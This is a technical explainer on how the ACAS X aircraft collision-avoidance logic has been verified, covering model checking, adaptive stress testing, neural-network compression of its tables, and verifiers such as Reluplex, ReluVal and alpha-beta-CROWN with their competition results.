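*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, since the intruder's pilot may make things worse by mistake. It proves that, from certain starting positions, the ownship always has a manoeuvre that avoids an NMAC, whatever the intruder does within set limits. The ownship must be able to out-accelerate the intruder, or no such guarantee is possible. These theorems are weaker than the original ones in one respect, because they show only that at least one suitable manoeuvre exists, while the originals cover every way of complying with an advisory.

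Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues later adapted the safeable regions to test neural networks (*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, 2019).

### Checking the policy within its own model

von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, took a different approach and analysed the Markov decision process (MDP) itself. They did not have access to the current version of ACAS X, so they rebuilt an early prototype from Lincoln Laboratory's published reports, with 4.8 million states. They then used probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of an event from every state of a model. Unlike simulation, it cannot miss a rare event that the model contains.

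Among encounters that began 40 seconds before the aircraft met, the highest probability of an NMAC was about 7 in 10,000. Among only those cases in which the pilot responded immediately to every advisory, it was about 2 in 100 million. So nearly all the risk in the model came from slow or missing responses. In a typical remaining case, the intruder changed its climb rate and then changed it back just as the ownship began to respond.

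Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also looked for split advisories, in which the system alerts, cancels the alert and then alerts again. Some occurred even with a pilot who always responded at once. They suspected that the prototype's cost settings were responsible. Reversing an advisory has the same cost as issuing a new one, but each second without an advisory earns a small reward. The policy could therefore lower its total cost slightly by going silent before changing direction. They did not confirm this explanation, but later versions of ACAS X added an online cost for restarting an advisory too soon.

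They recomputed the policy on finer grids with the same costs, expecting it to become safer. Its average cost fell, but it issued fewer alerts and allowed significantly more NMACs. The finer grid had changed the balance between the penalties, so the optimisation lowered the average cost by allowing more NMACs.

The grid also affects how safe a policy appears. The table below shows the estimated risk in each test of the same policy, the original prototype. The encounters were chosen to make a collision likely.

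| Test of the same policy | NMACs per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Grid twice as fine as the original | 4.9 |
| Grid 5 times as fine for vertical rates and 10 times for altitude | 2.9 |
| Simulation without a grid | About 2.5 |

Model checking therefore gives exact results only for the model it checks. Here the coarser grids overstated the risk, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou warn that they may not always do so. The choice of grid can also change how policies compare. One new policy beat the original on every measure on one grid, but issued slightly more alerts and reversals than the original on a finer grid.

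They therefore suggested choosing targets first and letting a program find the costs. The designers specify the highest acceptable rates of events such as NMACs, alerts and reversals. The program computes the best policy for several sets of costs and uses the results to work out where better compromises might be. It continues until it finds a policy that meets every target or proves that none exists. This can take exponentially long in the worst case, but a little over 100 policies were enough in their experiments. On a grid twice as fine, the method produced a policy with about 2.1 NMACs per 10,000 simulated encounters, compared with about 2.5 for the original.

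### Searching for likely collisions

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures in a simulation of the complete system, so it can include the tracking and coordination software that the other methods leave out. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to ACAS X for the FAA's validation team.

Ordinary simulations rarely produce an NMAC, so adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to choose the random numbers that determine how the pilots fly when they are not following an advisory. The program receives a reward if the encounter ends in an NMAC, and otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of the movements it chose. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole path's probability, so the program learns to look for the most likely path to an NMAC.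 The method works without access to the system's internals, which was useful because the FAA supplied ACAS X only as compiled software.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft that both carried Run 13 and found an NMAC in 18 of them. They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft and found an NMAC in 25 of them. These are not collision rates, because the starting positions were already dangerous and the program was designed to cause a collision. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found no NMACs in the same computing time.

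Many of the two-aircraft failures depended on unlucky timing. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had issued an advisory but before the pilots responded, so the aircraft told to climb was now below the other. Other failures involved a sudden, steep manoeuvre just before the aircraft passed, or a pilot who moved the wrong way before complying. Alerting earlier could prevent some of these failures, but it would also cause more needless alerts.

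Some of the three-aircraft failures exposed a weakness in coordination. Each pair of aircraft agrees separately on which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages flies level while the others go around it. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The development team already knew of the problem, which also affects TCAS, and the teams for both systems were working on it.

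Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system fails and the other does not. They compared Run 15 of ACAS X with TCAS Version 7.1 in 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each. ACAS X alone failed on 28 of the 27,000 paths, and TCAS alone on 39. The 28 paths came from only 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so the difference comes from few independent cases. The individual examples are more informative than the totals. In some, ACAS X failed because it alerted later than TCAS, which left too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending very fast.

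If the search finds no NMAC, it may have missed one. The search also covers only the kinds of disturbance that the simulator can vary. In these tests, the sensors had no random errors and the pilots always complied after a fixed delay, so the search could not reveal ACAS Xa's sensitivity to altitude errors or to pilots who ignore advisories.

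## Why were the tables compressed into neural networks, and how faithful were the copies?

The horizontal table of the early ACAS Xu prototype was too large for onboard aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained a neural network to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. The network chose the same advisory as the table at 98% of the grid points but was less accurate where the aircraft had to turn.

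### A table of 600 million numbers

The horizontal logic tells the ownship to turn, so its table describes the encounter as seen from above. It uses seven variables:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation
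- the previous advisory

The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict," a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. The developers made the table 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the scores varied smoothly. That left 120 million grid points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up 2.4 GB at four bytes each.

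Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted the logic to run on existing equipment. There was no formal limit on storage, but Julian and colleagues judged that anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

Simpler methods left the tables too large or changed too many advisories. Storing each number in two bytes had worked for the vertical tables of ACAS Xa, but here it would still leave 1.2 GB. In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues tested "origami" compression, which stores similar parts of the table only once, including parts that are mirror images (*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). The most accurate version changed the best advisory at only 0.34% of grid points but was 813 MB. The smallest was 173 MB and changed the best advisory at 11.6% of points. The 2018 paper also tried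 decision trees, which sort states into groups with a series of thresholds and store the average scores of each group. Trees of up to 100 MB still gave the wrong advisory at more than 6% of grid points.

### Training a network to copy the table

The network takes the seven variables as inputs and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. It has six hidden layers and about 600,000 adjustable numbers, which take up 2.4 MB. Training adjusted these numbers to reduce a measure of error called the loss, and took 1,200 passes through the whole table over four days.

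In most machine learning, developers hold back some examples to test the network on cases it was not trained on. Here the tables give the correct scores at every grid point, so the developers can train on all of them and then check all of them. Christensen and colleagues, who took the same approach with HCAS and VCAS, describe the task as compressing a known function.

The usual loss is the squared difference between the network's score and the table's. Minimizing it produces accurate scores, but small errors can still reverse the order of two advisories whose scores are close, as the invented example below shows. Higher scores are better in this example, whereas the networks that researchers later verified give the best advisory the lowest score.

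| | Score for "weak left" | Score for "strong left" | Advisory | Squared error | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10.0 | 9.6 | Weak left | | |
| Network A | 9.7 | 9.8 | Strong left | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Network B | 10.4 | 9.2 | Weak left | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Network A has the lower squared error because its scores are closer to the table's, even though it gives a different advisory. If the second advisory were "clear of conflict", the same small errors would cancel the alert.

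Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the squared error when the network underestimates the best advisory or overestimates any other. The multiplier for the best advisory is four times as large because there are four other advisories. With the example's multipliers of 8 and 2, network A's loss is 8 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.2² = 0.80. Network B's errors widen the gap between the two advisories, so they receive no extra penalty, and the loss favours network B.

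It would be simpler to train the network to name only the best advisory, but the system still needs the scores during flight.

With the asymmetric loss, the network preserved 90% to 94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72% to 74% with plain squared error. It gave the wrong advisory at 2.02% of the grid's 120 million points, or about 2.4 million. This overall error rate is lower than the rate for turn advisories because most points need no turn, and the network rarely makes mistakes there.

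The network copied the rest of the ranking less accurately. In the 2016 version, Julian and colleagues found that the network's best advisory differed from the table's at 2.07% of grid points, its top two at 23.8%, and its full order of all five at 37.9%. The order below first place matters because online costs, uncertainty about the state or a second intruder can make the second-best advisory the best one.

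### From one network to 45

The single network was small, but it took about 50 times as long as a table lookup. One calculation took only 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but the system may have to track 30 intruders and evaluate several possible states for each. That requires hundreds of calculations every second on older, slower hardware.

Julian and colleagues first tried removing the connections with the smallest weights. Removing 60% of the connections doubled the error rate, and the gain in speed would still have been too small.

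They then divided the table into 45 parts and trained a small network on each. Each part covers one of the five possible previous advisories and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. Each network therefore needs only the other five variables as inputs. The system runs only the network that applies to the current situation, which takes 3% less time than a table lookup. Together, the 45 networks need about as much memory as the single large network.

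The networks in this study have six hidden layers of 45 units each. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analysed networks with six layers of 50 units each, so the simulation results below may not apply exactly to the networks in the best-known proofs.

### The networks in simulation

In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the single large network had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs), 4% fewer alerts and 7% fewer reversals than the table.

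The developers then changed the table because it issued too many split advisories, or interrupted alerts. Julian and colleagues compared the 45 networks with this updated table in 10 million encounters:

| | NMACs per 100,000 encounters | Probability of an alert | Probability of a reversal | Probability of a split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 14.7 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| First 45 networks | 18.5 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
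| After removing a jump in the scores | 15.6 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| After also allowing for online costs | 14.5 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first 45 networks had 25% more NMACs than the table and 76% more reversals. Two changes to the training fixed most of this.

The first change dealt with a sudden jump in the table's scores. If the system is already alerting and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other on their present courses, the table adds a penalty to "clear of conflict". The penalty stops abruptly at the 4,000 ft limit. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so the networks fitted the jump badly, and fitting it also made them less accurate elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and used a formula to add it back to the networks' output.

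The second change corrected a side effect of the asymmetric loss. After a strong turn, the system applies an online cost to weak turns and "clear of conflict" so that it does not end the strong turn too early. Suppose this cost is 1 in the example above. The table's score for "weak left" falls from 10.0 to 9.0, below the 9.6 for "strong left", so the advisory changes to "strong left". In network B, the score for "weak left" falls from 10.4 to 9.4, which is still above the 9.2 for "strong left". The loss had tended to widen the gap between the advisories' scores, making the networks less responsive to online costs. The solution was to apply the online costs to the table's scores before deciding which advisory the loss should treat as best.

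The final networks did better than the table on every measure except reversals, which were 16% more frequent. But they had only 1.4% fewer NMACs, or about 21 fewer in 10 million encounters, and the paper gives no margin of error. The results support the claim that the networks were about as safe as the table in these simulations, but are weak evidence that they were safer.

### Did smoothing help?

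Julian and colleagues attribute the network's better performance than the original table to smoothing. The vertical prototype averages the scores of neighbouring grid points, but the horizontal one uses the score of the nearest point, so its advisories change in steps. A network's scores change gradually between grid points. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided an NMAC.

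The single network's results fit this explanation, because it had fewer NMACs without alerting more often. One of the origami tables also reduced NMACs, by 16%, but it did so by alerting in 65% of encounters instead of 55%.

But smoothing is not enough by itself. The first 45 networks' scores also changed smoothly with distance, direction and speed, yet those networks had more NMACs than the table. Running the original table with averaging between grid points, to see whether it improves as much as the network did, would test the explanation directly, but neither paper reports doing this.

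The 2016 paper also cautions that its encounters focus on near misses, so the reduction in alerts might not carry over to a wider range of traffic. Good average results can also hide specific failures. Bak and Tran later found collisions at combinations of speeds that random simulation would rarely reach (*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, 2022).

### Later checks and other compressed versions

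In 2026, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* compared five of the 45 public networks with the certified ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables at 92% to 99% of points where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but at only 57% to 70% of points where the advisory was a turn.

These figures measure something different from the 90% to 94% that Julian and colleagues reported, which may explain part of why they look much worse. The developers trained the networks on the prototype table, which has 120 million points. The certified logic has five tables with about 90 million points each, so some of the disagreement may come from changes to the policy. It is also unclear whether the comparison used only the values of time to vertical conflict that each network was built for. The results do show that the public networks are a poor substitute for the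 standardised tables.

Outsiders cannot easily make the fairer comparison, because the training data for the 45 networks is not public, as *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) notes. Some researchers instead use test points labelled by the networks themselves. With these they can check whether a modified network still agrees with the original, but not whether either agrees with the table.

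Networks for the simplified systems match their tables more closely. Christensen and colleagues report agreement at 99.65% of grid points for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS. Their task was easier because each HCAS network covers only 53,792 points and the networks learn which advisory is best but not the scores. In their tests on VCAS, small networks trained on the full scores with plain squared error typically made at least ten times as many mistakes.

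Christensen and colleagues suspect that many of the HCAS errors occur where angles wrap around. An intruder directly behind the ownship can have a direction of either 180 or −180 degrees. These values describe the same position but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, so the network's structure doesn't guarantee the same advisory for both.

The 2026 study of the certified tables also offers decision diagrams as an alternative to neural networks. They reproduce the advisory at every grid point exactly and take 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, or about 12 MB for all five, so they would meet the 120 MB target if the system needed only the best advisory. But they leave out the scores that ACAS Xu uses to handle several intruders, and adding the scores would make them much larger.

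### What compression changes for assurance

In the prototype table, each entry applies to a small region of states around its grid point. Checking all 120 million entries would therefore cover every advisory the table can give when the state is known exactly. Engineers can correct a wrong entry without affecting the others.

A network calculates scores for any combination of distance, angles and speeds, including the infinitely many between grid points, instead of storing a list of entries. Comparing it with the table reveals every grid point where the two disagree, but the network can agree with the table at two neighbouring points and still give a bad advisory between them. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, make the same point about simulation, which tests only a finite number of encounters.

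A network is also harder to correct than a table, because each of its adjustable numbers can affect its output across many situations. When Julian and colleagues removed connections, the advisories changed in scattered places throughout the plots. Retraining a network to fix one error can introduce others, so engineers have to check the whole network again.

Developers also cannot compare a network with RTCA's file number by number, as they can with a table, so they need another way to show that the network is acceptable. They can try to prove statements about whole ranges of inputs, as Reluplex does, or keep parts of the original table alongside the network. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* explores the second approach.

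## How does Reluplex prove a statement about a network, and what have it and its successors proved?

Reluplex takes a range of inputs and a condition on a network's output, and searches the range for a counterexample, an input that breaks the condition. If it shows there is none, the condition holds for every input in the range, including those between the grid points of the original table. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues tested ten conditions on the 45 early ACAS Xu networks. They proved six on every network they tried, found counterexamples to two others, and ran out of time on all or part of the remaining two. Newer programs are much faster. But each condition concerns the network's output at a single moment, and even proving all ten would not show that the aircraft avoid a collision.

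### Why the problem is hard

A ReLU unit is on when it outputs its weighted sum and off when it outputs zero. If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations, and standard software could quickly check whether any input in the range breaks the condition. But the units' states depend on the input, and each of these networks has 300 units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

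Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. The proof starts from a well-known NP-complete puzzle called 3-SAT. It consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate this clause:

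1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 otherwise. A network can evaluate all the clauses this way and add up the results. If there are n clauses, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the total n. A program that could quickly answer every such question about networks could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

This result concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues expected networks used in practice to often be easier, because many units have only one possible state within the range being checked.

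### Repairing a trial solution

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear equations whose variables must stay within given bounds. Simplex starts from trial values that may violate some of the bounds. It moves one variable back within its bounds and adjusts others to keep the equations true. It repeats this until all the variables are within their bounds, or until it reaches one that no adjustment can bring back, in which case the problem has no solution.

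Simplex cannot handle a ReLU unit directly, because the unit's output is not a linear function of its input. Reluplex therefore gives each unit two variables, one for the weighted sum that enters it and one for its output. The values of these two variables may temporarily violate the ReLU relation. The program first repairs variables that are out of bounds, then pairs that violate the ReLU relation. Repairing a pair may push other variables out of bounds again.

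The worked example in the paper is a network with one input, x, and two ReLU units. The first unit receives x and the second receives −x. If p and q are the values that enter the two units, and P and Q are their outputs, the network is:

p = x, q = −x, P = max(0, p), Q = max(0, q), y = P + Q

To check whether the output y can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1, Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and makes the following repairs.

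| Repair | x | p | P | q | Q | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y does not equal P + Q |
| Raise P | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | P does not equal max(0, p) |
| Raise p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p does not equal x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q does not equal −x |
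| Lower q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The answer is yes, since an input of 0.5 gives an output of 0.5. The program did not have to check the on and off cases of each unit separately.

### Splitting into cases

Repairs alone are not always enough. Suppose x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and we want to know whether y can reach 1.5. It cannot, because this network's output is the absolute value of x, but Reluplex has to prove this without being given that fact.

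It can begin by tightening bounds. Both p and q are between −1 and 1, so P and Q are at most 1 and y is at most 2. That still leaves room for 1.5. The program then splits the problem according to the state of the first unit:

- If p is at least 0, then x is between 0 and 1 and q is at most 0. The second unit is off, so y equals P, which is at most 1.
- If p is at most 0, the first unit is off, so y equals Q, which is at most 1.

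Neither case allows 1.5, so the proof is complete. One split was enough for two units because the new bounds on x also determined the state of the second unit.

The same effect makes larger networks manageable. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing its pair five times. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others. When Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it also identifies the split that caused it. If that was the fifth of eight nested splits, it can abandon the sixth, seventh and eighth at once. The longest set of proofs, for one property on 41 networks, took about 1.5 million splits.

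Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. The logic solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none, Yices and MathSat answered two each, and the optimisation program Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. All eight questions had solutions, so the comparison did not test how well the programs prove that no solution exists.

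### The ten properties

The table below states the ten ACAS Xu properties in plain words. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Times are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| | Property | Networks tested | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
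| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all | 8 hours |
| 4 | If the intruder is straight ahead and flying the same way but more slowly, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all | 3 hours |
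| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
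| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is "strong left" even if the last one was "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" (a different network and range from property 6) | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

The formal versions contain exact numbers. Property 3 applies when all of the following are true:

- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away.
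- Its direction is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the ownship's by at least 3.10 radians, which puts it within 2.4 degrees of flying directly towards the ownship.
- The ownship's speed is at least 980 ft/s and the intruder's is at least 960 ft/s.

To prove the property, Reluplex searches this range for an input that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. It found no such input in any of the 42 networks. Katz and colleagues left out the other three networks, which apply when there is no previous advisory and a vertical conflict is at least 60 seconds away.

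### What the counterexamples revealed

A counterexample can mean that either the network or the property is wrong. Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 networks that broke property 2 were behaving acceptably. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so if the aircraft is already turning, "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. No independent specification existed, so the developers had to judge what the networks should do.

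After about 11 hours of checking property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advisory wrongly differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the input could change one network's advisory at five arbitrary points. At three of the points, the advisory stayed the same even when every input value could change by up to 0.1 in the network's own units. At another, Reluplex found a different advisory within 0.05 but proved that there was none within 0.025.

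In these tests, proofs took longer when the inputs could change more. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds when the inputs could change by 0.01, and about 4 hours when they could change by 0.1. Katz and colleagues tried to prove a similar property for all inputs at once, which requires comparing two copies of the network, but succeeded only with small networks.

### Calculating limits on the output

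Many later verifiers calculate bounds on the network's output instead of searching for a particular solution. If every value within the bounds meets the condition, the condition holds. ReluVal, which Wang, Pei and colleagues presented in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), was an early example.

Reluplex's developers illustrate the method with a tiny network that steers an aircraft. The inputs are the intruder's distance d, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach a, between 1 and 5. One unit computes 2d + 3a and another computes d + a. The output is the steering angle, which equals the first value minus the second and must not exceed 20.

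The first unit's value is between 11 and 27, and the second's is between 5 and 11. Subtracting the second range from the first gives an output between 0 and 22, which is too wide to prove the condition. But the output can't be 22, because d and a would need their highest values in the first unit and their lowest in the second. ReluVal avoids this problem by keeping the formulas and subtracting those instead. The output is (2d + 3a) − (d + a) = d + 2a, which is between 6 and 16, so the condition holds.

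ReluVal can keep a formula only while it is known whether a unit is on or off. If the unit could be either, the program replaces the formula with numbers, which widens the limits. It then cuts the input range in half and examines each half. In the earlier example with x between −1 and 1, the limit on y is 2 for the whole range but 1 for each half, so y cannot reach 1.5.

Wang and colleagues describe ReluVal as 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but the gain varied widely among the fifteen properties they tested, which included the original ten. ReluVal was almost no faster on property 2, but it checked one of the new properties in a tenth of a second instead of 43 minutes. Adding up their measurements, we find that the total running time fell from at least 420 hours to 49, a factor of about 8.5. Part of the gain came from examining many pieces of the input range in parallel.

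The improvement mattered most on properties for which Reluplex had run out of time. ReluVal finished property 1 on all 45 networks in about 4 hours, while Reluplex had run for more than 5 days without finishing. ReluVal completed property 7 in under 3 hours and property 8 in 40 seconds.

Wang and colleagues also compared ReluVal with a standard attack that starts from chosen inputs and repeatedly changes them in the direction that makes a violation more likely. In 40 cases that had counterexamples, the attack found 6 with ten starting points and 24 with fifty, while ReluVal found all 40. ReluVal can also locate the part of an input range where violations occur. In one test, a network was supposed to advise "strong right" at every distance from 400 to 10,000 ft, with the angles and speeds fixed. ReluVal proved that it did so up to about 6,400 ft and placed the violations beyond that distance.

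### Lines, stars and cases

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) then introduced Neurify, which keeps a formula even for a unit that might be on or off. It encloses the unit's output between straight lines. For example, if a unit's input z is between −1 and 1, its output is at most (z + 1)/2. In the network with x between −1 and 1, this gives P ≤ (x + 1)/2 and Q ≤ (1 − x)/2. The two limits add up to 1, so y cannot reach 1.5, and the proof needs no splits.

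On larger networks the lines bound the output too loosely, so Neurify also splits uncertain units into on and off cases, starting with those that most affect the output. Its developers report that it was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal and 5,000 times faster than Reluplex.

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, instead follow the whole set of possible inputs through the network. They represent the set as a "star", made up of a centre, a list of directions, and limits on how far the set extends in combinations of those directions. The weighted sums in a layer move and stretch the star. If a ReLU unit's input can be either positive or negative, the star is then split in two. The positive part stays unchanged, and the unit's value is set to zero throughout the negative part.

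The exact version of this method computes every output the network can produce. If some outputs break the condition, the program can find all the inputs that produce them, whereas Reluplex would give a single counterexample. The number of stars can double at every unit, although in practice it grows much more slowly. A faster, approximate version keeps one star per layer by enclosing uncertain units between lines, as Neurify does. Any property it proves should hold, although it can fail to prove some that do. On the ACAS Xu networks, the exact version was about 19 times faster than Reluplex on a multi-core computer, and the approximate version 118 times faster.

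Researchers from the Reluplex team developed Marabou, a direct successor that combines repairs and case splits with symbolic bounds. Other work still builds on the original algorithm. For example, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies it to the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

Programs that use the most successful current design, branch and bound, calculate limits with straight lines, split the problem if the limits are inconclusive, and discard each case once its limits settle the answer. The leading program of this kind, alpha-beta-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of these lines to make the final limits as tight as possible, and includes the information from each split in the calculation. It runs on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once.

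### The verification competitions

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The 2025 edition included 186 questions about ACAS Xu, covering properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programs had 116 seconds for each question. The original runs had taken from seconds to days, and some never finished.

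Alpha-beta-CROWN came first. In the main part of the competition it answered 2,575 questions correctly, and the runner-up, NeuralSAT, answered 2,437. The organisers also calculated scores that allowed for tiny rounding differences. On these, alpha-beta-CROWN received the maximum of 1,600 points across 16 sets of questions, so no other program scored higher on any set, including the ACAS Xu set. The competition gave no bonus for speed that year, so the scores do not show how far below 116 seconds its times were.

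The ACAS Xu networks are now among the smaller tests. Each has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, while the largest network in the 2025 competition had 138 million. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports 12 main sets of questions and 8 additional ones, and the 2025 competition had 16 and 9. The developers of one new set consider many established questions so easy or so hard that they don't distinguish between modern verifiers. They rewrite networks from older sets, including ACAS Xu, to make them harder to verify without changing the function each network computes.

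Network size alone is a poor guide to what verifiers can do. The 138-million-parameter network classifies images, and some of the questions about it let only one pixel of one picture change. Its inclusion in the competition does not mean that the programs could answer every question about it. The competition's two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as large language models, had only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each.

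Questions about ACAS Xu cover much wider input ranges, but there are only five inputs, so a program can cut the ranges into small pieces and examine each one. Neurify's developers note that this splitting becomes drastically less effective as the number of inputs grows, and even a small colour image has 3,072.

These results may no longer be the best available, because the next competition's results were due to be presented in Lisbon in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

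### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* gives the example of (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), which produce slightly different results on a computer. Over the thousands of operations in a network, these rounding errors can build up until a verifier reports that an unsafe network is safe.

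Katz and colleagues used ordinary rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 simplex steps, the program measured the accumulated error. If the error exceeded one millionth, the program rebuilt its current equations from the original ones. In most runs, it rebuilt them no more than twice. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this precaution increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee their correctness.

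Some of the results were wrong. Wang and colleagues found that two of the 35 networks with reported counterexamples to property 2 had none. Rounding had produced the false ones. Running the network on a supposed counterexample easily exposes such a mistake, but a false proof is harder to detect because there is no single input to try.

ReluVal deals with the problem by always rounding limits outwards. Suppose a value is between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002, and the computer keeps only seven decimal places. Ordinary rounding turns both limits into zero. If the next layer multiplies the value by 1,000, the computed range is still exactly zero, although the true value is at least 0.00001. Outward rounding widens the range slightly so that it always contains the true value.

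In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that broke a condition on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. So they published two rankings, one of which accepted counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. In that ranking, the organisers counted some answers from five of the seven programs as wrong, from 2 for PyRAT to 437 for SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not guarantee its proofs. The other two, alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum, had no answers counted as wrong.

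The competition deducts 150 points for each wrong answer and awards 10 for each correct one. But the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so if a verifier wrongly declares that a condition holds, the mistake goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample. Some sets of questions therefore use artificial networks with known answers. One contains only networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any claim of a proof indicates a bug.

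Similarly, an onboard computer may round differently from the machine that ran the verification. If two advisories have almost the same score, the aircraft could then choose a different one from the one assumed in the proof.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but accepting a proof that none exists requires trusting the verifier. Verifiers are complicated programs. Neurify, for example, has about 26,000 lines of code.

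A proof certificate reduces the amount of software that has to be correct. The verifier outputs its proof in enough detail for a much simpler program to check. To prove that y cannot reach 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1, a certificate could list the two cases, p ≥ 0 and p ≤ 0. For the first case it would list y = x, x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5, which together imply that 1.5 ≤ 1. The second case leads to the same contradiction with −x in place of x. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and that each contradiction follows. If it uses exact arithmetic, it will also catch errors caused by the verifier's rounding.

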